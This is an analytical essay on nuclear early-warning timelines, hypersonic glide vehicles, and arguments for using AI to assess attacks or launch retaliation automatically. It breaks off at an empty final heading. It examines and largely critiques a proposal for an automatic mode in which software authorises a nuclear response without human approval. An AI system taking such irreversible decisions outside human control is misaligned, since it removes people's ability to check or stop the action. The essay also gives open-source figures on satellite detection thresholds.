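# Hypersonic missiles, shorter warning times and the case for AI in nuclear early warning

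## How a missile warning becomes a launch decision

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States and Russia have run early-warning networks of satellites and radars since the Cold War, and China is developing its own, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Crews watch the sensors around the clock and report any apparent attack up a chain that ends, in the United States, with the president. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, so a president who wants to fire back before the warheads land has less time than that to hear the warning and decide whether to believe it.

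Newer weapons have raised the worry that the half hour is shrinking. A hypersonic glide vehicle carries a warhead and, after a rocket lifts it, glides unpowered through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. A fractional orbital weapon enters low orbit and comes down on its target before completing a lap of the Earth. Cruise missiles that radars struggle to detect are another concern. Some strategists conclude that people will no longer be able to assess a warning in time and that software, including machine learning, must do it for them. Critics reply that warning was already a matter of minutes in the Cold War, that the new weapons are often no faster than the old ones, and that a country whose forces can survive an attack need not hurry. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, wrote to a Senate committee that his command would use AI to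 speed up human decisions while keeping a human "in the loop" for every critical action (quoted in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*).

The dispute is about minutes, and the ordinary case, a Russian ICBM on its usual path, shows where they go.

### Satellites first, then radars

An ICBM's engines burn for the first four to seven minutes of its flight, and infrared satellites watch for the hot exhaust plume. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) puts the first detection at about one minute after launch. The data go at once to crews at NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack), Strategic Command (which is responsible for US nuclear forces) and the Pentagon's war room. Analysts can work out the launch site, booster type and path of climb from the plume. They use the same clues to recognise satellite launches. The United States, China and Russia made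 303 of these in total in 2025, by the figures in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter 2026).

When the engines stop, the plume disappears, and ground radars have to find the warheads as they coast through space. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, lists long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom. The Department of the Air Force counts seven ground radars in its warning force, which together cover the polar approaches. A radar cannot see far past the horizon, so how early it detects an incoming object depends largely on the object's altitude. Wright and Fetter give a detection range of 4,000 to 5,000 km for warheads on an ordinary ICBM path and perhaps 1,000 km for an object at an altitude of 120 km. Because a coasting warhead follows a predictable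 curve, computers can use the radar track to work out where it will land.

The United States wants both kinds of evidence before it treats an attack as real. This rule, known as dual phenomenology, requires "two independent information sources using different physical principles", according to the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, which Chambers and colleagues quote. Two sources are safer because a fault in an infrared sensor, or an unusual source of heat, is unlikely to produce a matching false track on a radar a few minutes later. Under current doctrine, Wright and Fetter write, the president can launch the silo-based missiles on warning only if satellites and radars have both detected the attack. A weapon that radars detect late therefore delays confirmation, even if a satellite detected its launch.

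Two sensors can establish that missiles are coming, but not that they are nuclear, because the same kind of rocket can carry a conventional warhead. This point is central to War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*. The type of warhead becomes certain only when the missile reaches the end of its flight. The United States has space-based sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but by the time they detect one, the warning period is over.

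### The half hour, minute by minute

Drawing on Blair's timeline, Wright and Fetter tabulate what happens on the American side during an ICBM attack. A separate column covers a fractional orbital weapon, which detonates at minute 20.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the booster's plume and pass the data to warning crews |
| 1 to 4 | Analysts identify the launch site, booster type and ascent path |
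| 4 | Crews at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America, and their commanders receive a briefing |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10 | Radars detect the warheads, crews confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets |
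| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 30 | Warheads detonate |

In Blair's fuller version, the president takes about half a minute after minute 17 to tell the war room which option to execute and prove his or her identity with a code. The war room then formats and transmits an order about half the length of a tweet. By minute 22 the missile crews have authenticated it, set the targets, unlocked the missiles and sent the launch signal. The ICBMs leave their silos over the next five minutes, the last at about minute 27, when Blair expects the first Russian warheads to land. On these figures, if the president takes three minutes longer, the last missiles may still be in their silos when the warheads arrive.

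Blair puts radar detection of the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, while Wright and Fetter put it at minute 10. If detection comes at minute 15, the president spends five minutes weighing a response on satellite evidence alone, then has about two minutes once the attack counts as confirmed.

Blair's footnotes describe a less orderly process than a table can show. The Pentagon's war room may first have to ask the defense secretary for permission to alert the president, or the head of Strategic Command may call the president's mobile phone. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and about ten other senior figures join the conference if they get on the line in time, which they sometimes fail to do in exercises and real events. They mostly listen unless the president asks for their views. Blair also says he knew personally of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch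 order as a real one.

### Flight time, warning time and decision time

Arguments about new weapons often conflate flight time, warning time and decision time. Flight time runs from a missile's launch to its arrival. Warning time runs from the first detection that someone recognises as a possible attack until the weapon arrives. Decision time is the part of warning time from when leaders are told until an order would come too late.

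In the table above, the flight time is 30 minutes. Crews call the event a threat at about minute 4, which leaves about 26 minutes of warning time. The president hears of it between minutes 4 and 9 and must decide by about minute 17, so decision time is about 8 to 13 minutes, part of which is taken up by the briefing. If crews mistook a weapon for a satellite launch, it could fly for nearly half an hour and still give only a few minutes of warning.

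Flight time depends on the missile's path. A minimum-energy trajectory is the high arc that carries a ballistic missile a given distance with the least speed at the end of its boost. Wright and Fetter calculate that a missile on this path from Vypolzovo, the Russian ICBM field closest to Washington, would peak at about 1,370 km and cover the 7,500 km to Washington in about 30 minutes. A depressed trajectory is lower and flatter, which shortens the flight but reduces the missile's payload or range. Over the same distance, it would peak at about 300 km and take about 21 minutes, but the missile could carry only 80 percent of the payload. Wright and Fetter know of no public evidence that Russia or China has tested a long-range missile on a depressed trajectory.

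### How far official accounts agree

The timeline is an outsider's reconstruction, though Blair was unusually well placed to make it. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, he served as a launch officer for Minuteman ICBMs from 1972 to 1974 and later wrote a highly classified study of nuclear command systems for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He also campaigned for tighter controls on launching, and Global Zero, a group that wants to abolish nuclear weapons, published the timeline. The timeline cites no documents for the individual times. Its round numbers look like informed estimates for a single scenario, and the timing of almost any step could differ by minutes in a real event.

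Official and semi-official accounts give similar overall times. The Congressional Research Service gives about 30 minutes for missiles launched from Russian territory and perhaps half that for missiles launched from the sea nearer the US coast. It also passes on an estimate that a president would get under 10 minutes to take in the warning and choose a response, but it does not name the analysts behind it, so the figure may not be independent of Blair's. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, provides better corroboration. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) writes that there may be "only a matter of minutes to get everything done". After watching many exercises, he thinks it highly likely that a president would be unsure what to believe in those minutes.

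Chambers and colleagues disagree most sharply. They interviewed 33 specialists, including retired heads of Strategic Command, and dispute the common view that the process moves quickly from warning to launch, citing Blair's work among other sources of that view. They describe the process in phases, with officials going back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do about it. In their account, analysts weigh the sensor data against the international situation, and advisers often confer without the president and end the call because the alarm was false. A launch is possible but not the default, and the president can take as much time as he or she needs.

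Most of this apparent contradiction arises because the two sides have different situations in mind. Chambers and colleagues accept that in a massive attack on the silos the president would have "a limited number of minutes" to act before the ICBMs were lost. But they think such an attack extremely unlikely, and they expect most nuclear decisions to play out over hours or days. Blair's table covers only the extreme case. The official side therefore largely accepts that the president would have little time in a massive attack, but disputes how much that should worry anyone.

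### Who gives the order, and whether it has to be quick

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first wrote this rule down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and the Congressional Research Service notes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. In principle officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and changes to the order than to refusal. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. If the president dies, authority passes down the legal line of succession. Winnefeld warns that getting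 a usable decision from a successor during an attack would be very difficult. For this reason, planners fear a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut the links needed to order retaliation.

Launch on warning means ordering a nuclear launch after an attack is detected and before its warheads arrive. Officials often prefer the term "launch under attack." The option exists mainly for ICBMs, because the United States can detect an incoming attack on their silos but cannot move the missiles. Bombers can take off, and submarines at sea are very hard to find. The alternative, riding out an attack, means deciding on retaliation after the strike, with whatever forces have survived.

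Chambers and colleagues report that successive US administrations have kept the option to launch on warning but have had a policy of not relying on it for deterrence. They advise against giving it up, because an enemy who cannot be sure of catching the ICBMs in their silos is less likely to try. Even Blair's timeline combines launching on warning with launching after impact. Its submarines start firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and its bombers reach their launch points 8 to 12 hours after the attack began. The deadline at minute 17 applies to the silo missiles, and to a president who doubts that he or she, or the communications, will survive the half hour. Whether it should apply to anyone is a separate question about how much of the force would survive.

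Winnefeld proposes a middle option called "decide under attack". The president would order a response from submarines, bombers and any surviving ICBMs, delayed by a few hours. If the warning proved false, the president could cancel the order before any missiles were launched, since they cannot be recalled afterwards. If the attack was real and killed the president, the response would still go ahead. Winnefeld acknowledges one remaining danger, that the president might order a launch on a false warning and then be lost, or the whole command system might be, before anyone could cancel it. He considers the odds of this minuscule compared with those of a wrong decision made in a hurry. He bases that judgement on his experience of exercises, not on a calculation.

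## The argument that shorter warning requires AI, premise by premise

Winnefeld would deal with the short deadline by postponing the launch. In the same year, two other nuclear specialists proposed using AI to meet it. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) wrote in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Adam Lowther was then director of research and education at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Their article drew several rebuttals within weeks, and scholars still cite it when presenting the case for speed.

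### What Lowther and McGiffin asked for

Lowther and McGiffin write about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and people that carry warnings up to the president and orders down to the forces. They divide its work into detecting an attack, deciding on a response and directing the forces, and they call the shrinking of the time available for all this "attack-time compression". They acknowledge that it began long ago. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States and missiles cut that to half an hour or less, yet US officials remained confident that leaders could still act in time. Lowther and McGiffin think hypersonic weapons and hard-to-see cruise missiles have made that confidence unsafe. They also warn that an enemy might use cruise missiles to destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

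In their design, the president decides in peacetime how to respond to each kind of attack. Software then detects an attack, picks one of the approved responses and orders it. This goes further than Perimeter, the Soviet system designed to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if an attack had cut off the leadership. The American system would assess the incoming attack itself and would not have to wait for a nuclear explosion.

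They hedged the proposal by presenting it as the last of four options. The other three were building forces that could better absorb a first strike, striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and placing American missiles close to adversaries to push them into arms control. They wrote that the United States' choice among the four "is not our primary concern".

Two months later, Lowther (2019) answered the critics in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He wrote that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to get attention, and that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He kept AI as one of the four options and kept the premise about time, but he put more weight on a different danger, that both the peacetime command network and its hardened wartime backup might fail before the president could finish deciding. He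 also suggested that the usual order of detecting, deciding and directing could become "decide-detect-direct", with the decision made before there is anything to detect.

Five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin described a system with two modes in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after the election, the president would work through scenarios with advisers and choose responses in advance. In manual mode, software would process the warning data faster and show the president the chosen response that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis, the software would authorise that response without asking.

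The later design has more safeguards. Several algorithms of different kinds must agree before an assessment moves forward, and any disagreement goes to a human. Lowther and McGiffin keep dual phenomenology and rule out "general" AI, meaning a system with broad abilities of its own. They also keep automatic launch, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. The president would have chosen the responses in advance, but software would decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario was closest to it, even if the attack resembled none of them.

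### The four premises

Lowther and McGiffin do not set their argument out in numbered steps, but it depends on four claims:

1. New weapons are cutting the warning time that the United States can expect.
2. The time that remains is less than people need to assess an attack and decide on a response.
3. Software can shorten the assessment with an acceptable rate of error.
4. No other measure would protect the ability to retaliate as well.

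Lowther and McGiffin offer thin evidence that warning time is falling. The only flight time their 2019 article gives for a new weapon is six minutes, a figure for hypersonic cruise missiles from Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They put the speed of these missiles at Mach 5, roughly 1.5 km a second at high altitude, so one would cover about 540 km in six minutes. To arrive that quickly, it would have to come from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near the American coast, and the article describes such missiles as still in development. Later, the article gives six minutes, without a source, as the most time a president may have to make a decision. It thus uses the flight time of one weapon at short range as the decision time for an attack in general.

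The later article adds another cause, the number of weapons that Russia, China and North Korea are building. A larger attack could do more damage and might take longer to understand, but it would not arrive any sooner.

Lowther and McGiffin's later article supports the claim that people need more time with the Congressional Research Service's unattributed figure of less than 10 minutes, which describes an attack by ordinary ICBMs. If 10 minutes is too short, it was too short before anyone built a hypersonic glide vehicle, and the case for AI does not depend on new weapons. If it is enough, Lowther and McGiffin have to show how much less time the new weapons would leave the president, and they offer only the six-minute figure. Their point about practice is stronger. They write that presidents do not take part in the exercises their own command system runs, so a real attack would be on-the-job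 training. But a president could start attending exercises without any AI, as they suggest.

None of the three articles gives a numerical limit for acceptable error. In October 2019, Lowther argued that sceptics demand perfection from AI although people make mistakes too, and that layers of checks have prevented disaster so far and could do so again. The comparison with people is fair, but layers protect only if they fail independently. Algorithms with different designs can make the same mistake if they learned from the same data. Requiring them all to agree reduces false alarms but slows the process, because the confusing cases go back to people, who then have less time left.

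The first published reply, Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concentrated on the data. Field interviewed Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who pointed out that no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so an early-warning algorithm would have to learn from simulations. Lowther and McGiffin later answered that the existing system already collects plenty of data for training algorithms on narrow tasks, such as recognising the infrared signature of an ICBM launch. They and Horowitz can both be right, because missile tests and satellite launches supply real examples of rocket plumes, but nobody has a real example of a nuclear missile attack, and better AI does not fill that gap. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that recent advances make automated launch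 technically plausible, but still list malfunction and hacking among the reasons to avoid it.

Horowitz's other main concern was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without corroborating evidence. In simulations they trusted the report without any, and afterwards told the researchers that there had been some. Horowitz worried that a future Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, would not use his own judgement, "or that there is no Petrov".

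### Where the necessity comes from

If warning time is falling, people are too slow and the software works, then the software would help a president who wants to launch before the warheads land. The United States needs it only if the last claim is also true, that nothing else protects retaliation as well. This is because people are too slow only relative to a deadline, and there is a deadline only if the response cannot wait.

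Lowther and McGiffin address this only briefly. They object that relying on forces that can absorb a first strike would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the leadership, and damage to the arsenal and the command system. The objection about deaths is weaker than it looks, because launching on warning does not stop warheads already on their way. At best it could destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired, and software would not change that. Their other objections matter more, because a country whose leaders are dead and whose command links are cut may be unable to use its remaining weapons. This is why Lowther dwells on the command network in his reply to the critics.

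That worry is first a reason for better communications and a clearer line of succession. Faster assessment of warning is one of several possible responses. Lowther and McGiffin also say that the option of absorbing an attack would radically change a modernisation plan expected to cost $494 billion over a decade, with missiles moved from silos onto roads and railways. In that passage they do not discuss the American missile submarines already at sea. Horowitz told Field in 2019 that even if leaders have less time than they used to, a country with secure second-strike forces "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed", because it can always retaliate later. Field contrasted this with Lowther and McGiffin's point that a second strike means there has already been a first strike.

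Some critics reject the proposal while accepting much of its account of shrinking warning time. Ross Andersen's essay *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, reposted by Reader Supported News, grants that Lowther and McGiffin "are right about the decision window", but he rejects their remedy, as the title shows. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) begins by agreeing that Russia keeps fielding new nuclear forces, many of which seem "exotic and threatening", but the subtitle calls an American dead hand a dead issue.

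### Sorting data, judging an attack, triggering a response

"AI in early warning" can mean different things. In a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, Jill Hruby distinguishes between AI that makes communications and early warning more reliable, AI that supports decisions, and AI that launches retaliation automatically, and judges that the implications "vary dramatically". For the argument about speed, a slightly different division helps: software that sorts sensor data, software that judges whether an attack is under way, and software that triggers a response.

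Using AI for sorting has the widest support. An algorithm might pick a rocket plume out of the background, estimate the launch site and pass the result to a crew, which decides what it means. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, point out that both superpowers built what then counted as cutting-edge AI into detection and early warning during the Cold War. The two writers also take the Dead Hand debate seriously and think that people who dismiss it as a Hollywood fantasy miss the point. Chris McGuire, in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, goes further, saying that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex", with great benefits for early warning. He adds that the National Security Commission on AI, a US commission that reported in 2021, recommended restrictions only on decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that people often misremember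 this as a call to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether.

Software that judges an attack would take over the verdict that warning crews now reach about four minutes after launch. The manual mode in Lowther and McGiffin's later design works this way. When the algorithms agree, the assessment moves forward, and people step in only when the algorithms disagree. The president would still give the order, but it could rest on a judgement that no person had made. McGuire's phrase "early warning systems and detection capabilities" could cover this kind of software or only sorting. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) suggests that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but warns that its own limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

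Few people want software to trigger the response, though Lowther and McGiffin want it as an option for a crisis. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists meaningful human control of nuclear decisions among five principles for using AI. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan holds that launch decisions must stay with human leaders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he cites the November 2024 agreement on this between Presidents Biden and Xi as a sign of growing international consensus.

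Lowther and McGiffin's reasoning does not support limiting AI to assessment. In 2019 they considered AI that only helps people detect an attack and choose among planned options, and concluded that it might ease the time pressure "to a small degree". With at most six minutes for the president, they wrote, the problem would remain. If time is as short as they say, saving a few minutes of assessment is not enough, and only an automatic response meets the deadline. If the shortage is milder, assessment software may be worth having, but it is not necessary, because there are other ways to gain a few minutes. The software is necessary only in the narrow range between these cases, where people have too little time without it and enough with it. Their articles contain no estimate that puts the United States in that range.

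### Missile defence is a separate case

A dispute in 2026 shows how easily urgency about one use of AI carries over to another. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported for Semafor that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had questioned Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, in December 2025. If hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them, would the company refuse to help because it barred the use of its technology in autonomous weapons? People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The company called this account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

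The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post story, describes an ICBM instead and dates the meeting to January. In both versions the question was whether AI could help shoot missiles down. Michael has also described a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief. A president would not have to decide on retaliation within those 90 seconds, which are the time available to intercept the rising rocket. A defence official told the Post that no policy under consideration would let AI decide on nuclear use. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative replied that having a person in the loop leaves open how much AI will influence that person.

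### The argument from credibility

Another case for automation does not depend on warning time. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the launch to a computer may be more convincing, since the launch would no longer depend on a person's resolve. Lowther and McGiffin's later article combines this argument with the one about speed. They suggest that in a crisis the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, to encourage restraint. That announcement might work whether an attack took six minutes to arrive or thirty.

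Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested the credibility argument in survey experiments, circulated in 2025 as *Out of the Loop* and published as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened at least one nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against its troops. In one version Vladimir Putin kept the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the British public surveyed in September 2023, those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 percent in the other group. A second public sample of about 1,060, given milder wording, also found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically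 significant. The 117 members of Parliament surveyed in October 2024 read both versions. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent either way. Because the scenario involved a threat made in advance to protect an invasion, with no incoming missile to assess, the experiments did not test whether leaders have enough warning time. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automated launch despite its apparent bargaining value. They advise nuclear-armed states that face such threats to strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, which was the first of the four options that Lowther and McGiffin listed in 2019.

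## Whether hypersonic glide vehicles arrive sooner or are seen later

Lowther and McGiffin base their claim that warning time is falling partly on hypersonic weapons, but the only flight time they give is for a cruise missile fired from fairly close by. Glide vehicles are a better test of the claim, because a large rocket can send one from Russia to the United States. A glider could cut warning time by reaching its target sooner than a ballistic missile, or by escaping detection for longer. Discussions of "hypersonic" weapons often treat these two possibilities as one, though the evidence leads to different conclusions about each.

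*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) calculates when gliders would arrive and when they would be detected on flights between continents. Cameron Tracy then worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that favours arms control, and David Wright at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They concluded that gliders are a modest rather than revolutionary improvement on ballistic missiles. Their physics mostly supports that conclusion, but the conclusion needs qualifying for a president who wants to launch on warning.

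### Why a glider slows down

A glider's flight begins much like an ICBM's. A large rocket accelerates it and drops away, and the glider coasts above the atmosphere under gravity alone. It then re-enters the upper atmosphere and pulls up until it is flying almost level, about 50 km above the ground. From there it glides for thousands of kilometres. Near the target it can roll upside down so that its lift pushes it into a dive.

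Lift holds the glider up, but lift always brings drag. The ratio of one to the other is 15 to 20 for an aircraft flying below the speed of sound. It was about 2.6 for the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 (HTV-2), an experimental American glider that flew in 2010 and 2011 and that Tracy and Wright took as their example. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, derive equations for the glide, from which the loss of speed follows:

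deceleration = (g ÷ lift-to-drag ratio) × (1 − v² ÷ V²)

Here g is the pull of gravity, v is the glider's speed, and V is about 8 km a second, the speed at which the glider would stay up without lift. The last term appears because a very fast object flying round the curve of the Earth is partly in orbit, so the air has to support less of its weight. An HTV-2-like glider loses roughly 100 metres per second every minute at 6 km a second, and loses speed about twice as fast at 3 km a second. As it slows, it also sinks, because it needs denser air to hold it up. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider that starts at 6 km a second loses half its speed over 6,000 km.

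A ballistic warhead avoids nearly all of this drag by flying above the atmosphere, but it travels a longer path on the usual high arc. Whether it arrives before a glide vehicle depends on how high the arc is.

### Three paths on the same rocket

To make the comparison fair, Tracy and Wright put every payload on the same rocket, the Minotaur IV, which was adapted from the Peacekeeper ICBM and launched the HTV-2 in its tests. They gave the glider and the ballistic warhead the same 1,000 kg mass so that both would leave the rocket at essentially the same speed.

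Tracy and Wright based the re-entry and pull-up on a 2015 analysis of the HTV-2 flights by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. By those figures, the glider slows from 7.1 to 6.1 km a second during the pull-up. It begins to glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site and 49 km up. Acton estimated that a glider starting at that speed and about that height could cover 7,500 km. Tracy and Wright's program gave a maximum of 7,630 km for the same conditions, so the two models agree closely.

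They then sent all three payloads to a target 8,100 km away. The missile on a depressed trajectory arrived first, the glider second and the missile on a minimum-energy trajectory last. The glider has 5,000 km left when its glide begins. Covering that distance would take a little under 14 minutes at a constant 6.1 km a second, but takes about 16 with drag, for a total flight of about 26 or 27 minutes. Tracy and Wright give 25 minutes for the somewhat shorter trip from western Russia to the eastern United States.

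The table compares that figure with the ballistic flight times Wright and Fetter calculated for the 7,500 km from Vypolzovo to Washington. The last column adjusts Blair's timeline, in which the president must decide by about minute 17 of a 30-minute attack. It assumes that transmitting the order and launching the missiles would take as long as in his timeline, so each minute cut from the flight time moves the decision deadline one minute earlier.

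| Path from western Russia to the eastern United States | Flight time | Latest decision to launch silo missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-energy trajectory | about 30 minutes | about minute 17 |
| Glide vehicle | about 25 minutes | about minute 12 |
| Depressed trajectory | about 21 minutes | about minute 8 |

The ballistic and glider figures come from separate models, so the gaps between them are approximate. In Tracy and Wright's own comparison, the glider is only slightly slower than the depressed missile because they assumed the missile carried a warhead as heavy as the glider. A single modern nuclear warhead in its re-entry shell may weigh half as much or less. Tracy and Wright calculate that the same rocket with a 500 kg payload would cover 8,500 km on a depressed trajectory in about 21 minutes.

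Tracy and Wright call the glider's advantage over a minimum-energy trajectory modest and think gliders are unlikely to cut a defender's response time meaningfully. Five minutes is a modest part of a thirty-minute flight, but losing it would reduce decision time, on Blair's figures, from between 8 and 13 minutes to between 3 and 8. In the ordinary timeline the Strategic Command briefing ends at about minute 10, so the president would have two minutes left before the deadline for launching the silo missiles.

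An ordinary ICBM on a depressed trajectory would create the same problem, arriving even sooner than a glider, and the deadline would pass before the briefing had begun. But Russia has put a glider into service, whereas Wright and Fetter know of no public evidence that it has tested a long-range missile on a depressed trajectory. Gliders therefore shorten the flight time that American planners have reason to expect, but not the minimum flight time that was already possible with rockets.

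The number of gliders matters as well. Destroying the American silos would take hundreds of warheads, and if most of them came on ordinary ICBMs, those would still take about half an hour to arrive. A few gliders could do more damage to the command system than to the silos. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 18* raises the possibility of Russia striking the American leadership first, to delay a decision on retaliation until the main attack had arrived. A handful of weapons arriving five minutes early could be enough for that.

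Better aerodynamics would not change flight times much. Designers have proposed shapes with a lift-to-drag ratio of six or more, but Wright and Tracy note that the idea dates from the 1950s and has proved hard to turn into working vehicles. They calculated flight times for shorter-range gliders with different ratios and found little difference. A glider with less lift needs a faster launch to reach the same target, and the extra speed roughly makes up for the extra drag.

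Senior American officials have described gliders as much faster than this. In 2019 a senator asked the head of Strategic Command how long a Russian glider would take to reach the United States. He said a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and a hypersonic weapon "could be half of that, depending on where it is launched from". Tracy and Wright object that he compared a missile fired from Russia with a glider fired from much closer, and that a ballistic missile fired from close by would also arrive sooner. The commander did mention the launch point, but his answer still left the impression that the glider itself shortened the flight, and Tracy and Wright trace later press claims to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* agrees with them that a glider would not travel faster than a ballistic warhead.

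### What infrared satellites can detect

A glider that takes 25 minutes to arrive could still give less warning than an ICBM if nobody noticed it until late in its flight. But satellites should detect an intercontinental glider about a minute after launch, as in Blair's timeline, because it needs a rocket as large as an ICBM's, with the same bright plume.

The satellites normally lose track of an ICBM when its engines stop, because a warhead coasting through space is usually colder than 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. A glider is much hotter. Tracy and Wright calculated that the upper surface of a glider travelling at 5.4 km a second would be between 1,310 and 1,950 kelvin.

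Whether a satellite can detect that heat depends on how much infrared power the glider sends in the satellite's direction, in kilowatts per steradian (a steradian is a unit of solid angle). Tracy and Wright compared their glider with two estimates of what American satellites need:

| Satellites | Estimated detection threshold | Glider's speed and height when it falls below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
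| Defense Support Program, in service since the 1970s | 20 kW per steradian | 3.5 km a second, about 37 km up |
| A sensor resembling the newer Space-Based Infrared System | 6 kW per steradian | 1.6 km a second, about 26 km up |

A glider that starts at 6 km a second stays hot enough for the older satellites to detect for its first 19 minutes of gliding, which cover about three quarters of its maximum glide range. The trip from western Russia to the eastern United States involves only about 15 minutes of gliding, so on these numbers the glider would reach its target while even the older satellites could still detect it. The newer sensor could follow it for practically the whole glide.

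Tracy and Wright's heat calculation looks sound. For one set of flight conditions, their model gives 113 kW per steradian in one infrared band, and an independent, more elaborate simulation gave 105. Their model leaves out the glow of the hot gas around the glider, which would make the glider somewhat easier to detect.

The thresholds are less certain, because neither is an official specification. Two physicists, Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol, inferred the figure of 20 from the satellites' success in detecting Iraqi Scud missiles during the 1990–91 Gulf War. The figure of 6 comes from a 2004 study by the American Physical Society, which described a hypothetical sensor built from commercial technology. The calculation also assumes a satellite directly overhead, but the older satellites sit above the equator and see the polar regions at a slant, which could cut a glider's apparent brightness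 by up to half. The shortest routes from Russia to the United States pass through high latitudes, so the older satellites could lose a glider for part of that flight. Tracy and Wright acknowledge this in a footnote. Some of the newer satellites follow elongated orbits that give them a good view of the far north.

Officials have said that existing satellites are inadequate. In 2019 the director of the Missile Defense Agency told senators that gliders required a new constellation, and in 2020 the Pentagon's research chief described hypersonic weapons as "20 times dimmer, or more" than the targets that the newer satellites can track. Tracy and Wright reply that the Pentagon compared gliders with rocket plumes when it should have compared them with the satellites' detection thresholds. A large plume emits more than 1,000 kW per steradian, so something 20 times dimmer would still emit about 50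 kW per steradian, well above both thresholds.

Tracy and Wright attribute the officials' claims to the Pentagon's interest in funding for new weapons and satellites. A simpler explanation is that the officials were thinking about shooting gliders down. Interception requires a precise, continuous track, while a warning crew mainly needs to know that something is still coming. Another Congressional Research Service paper, which the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance reposted as *Report to Congress Hypersonic Missile Defense*, explains that most ground radars detect the weapon late, which leaves a defender minimal time to launch interceptors. A defender can be short of time in this way even if the president has had 20 minutes of warning.

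Designers could make a glider harder to detect by flying it more slowly or improving its shape. Wright and Tracy calculate that doubling the lift-to-drag ratio would lower the surface temperature by only about 10 percent. At around 1,600 kelvin, that would dim the glider by roughly 30 percent at the wavelengths the older satellites use, which matters near the detection threshold but would not hide a fast glider. Flying more slowly works better, but it lengthens the flight and shortens the range.

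### The missing radar track

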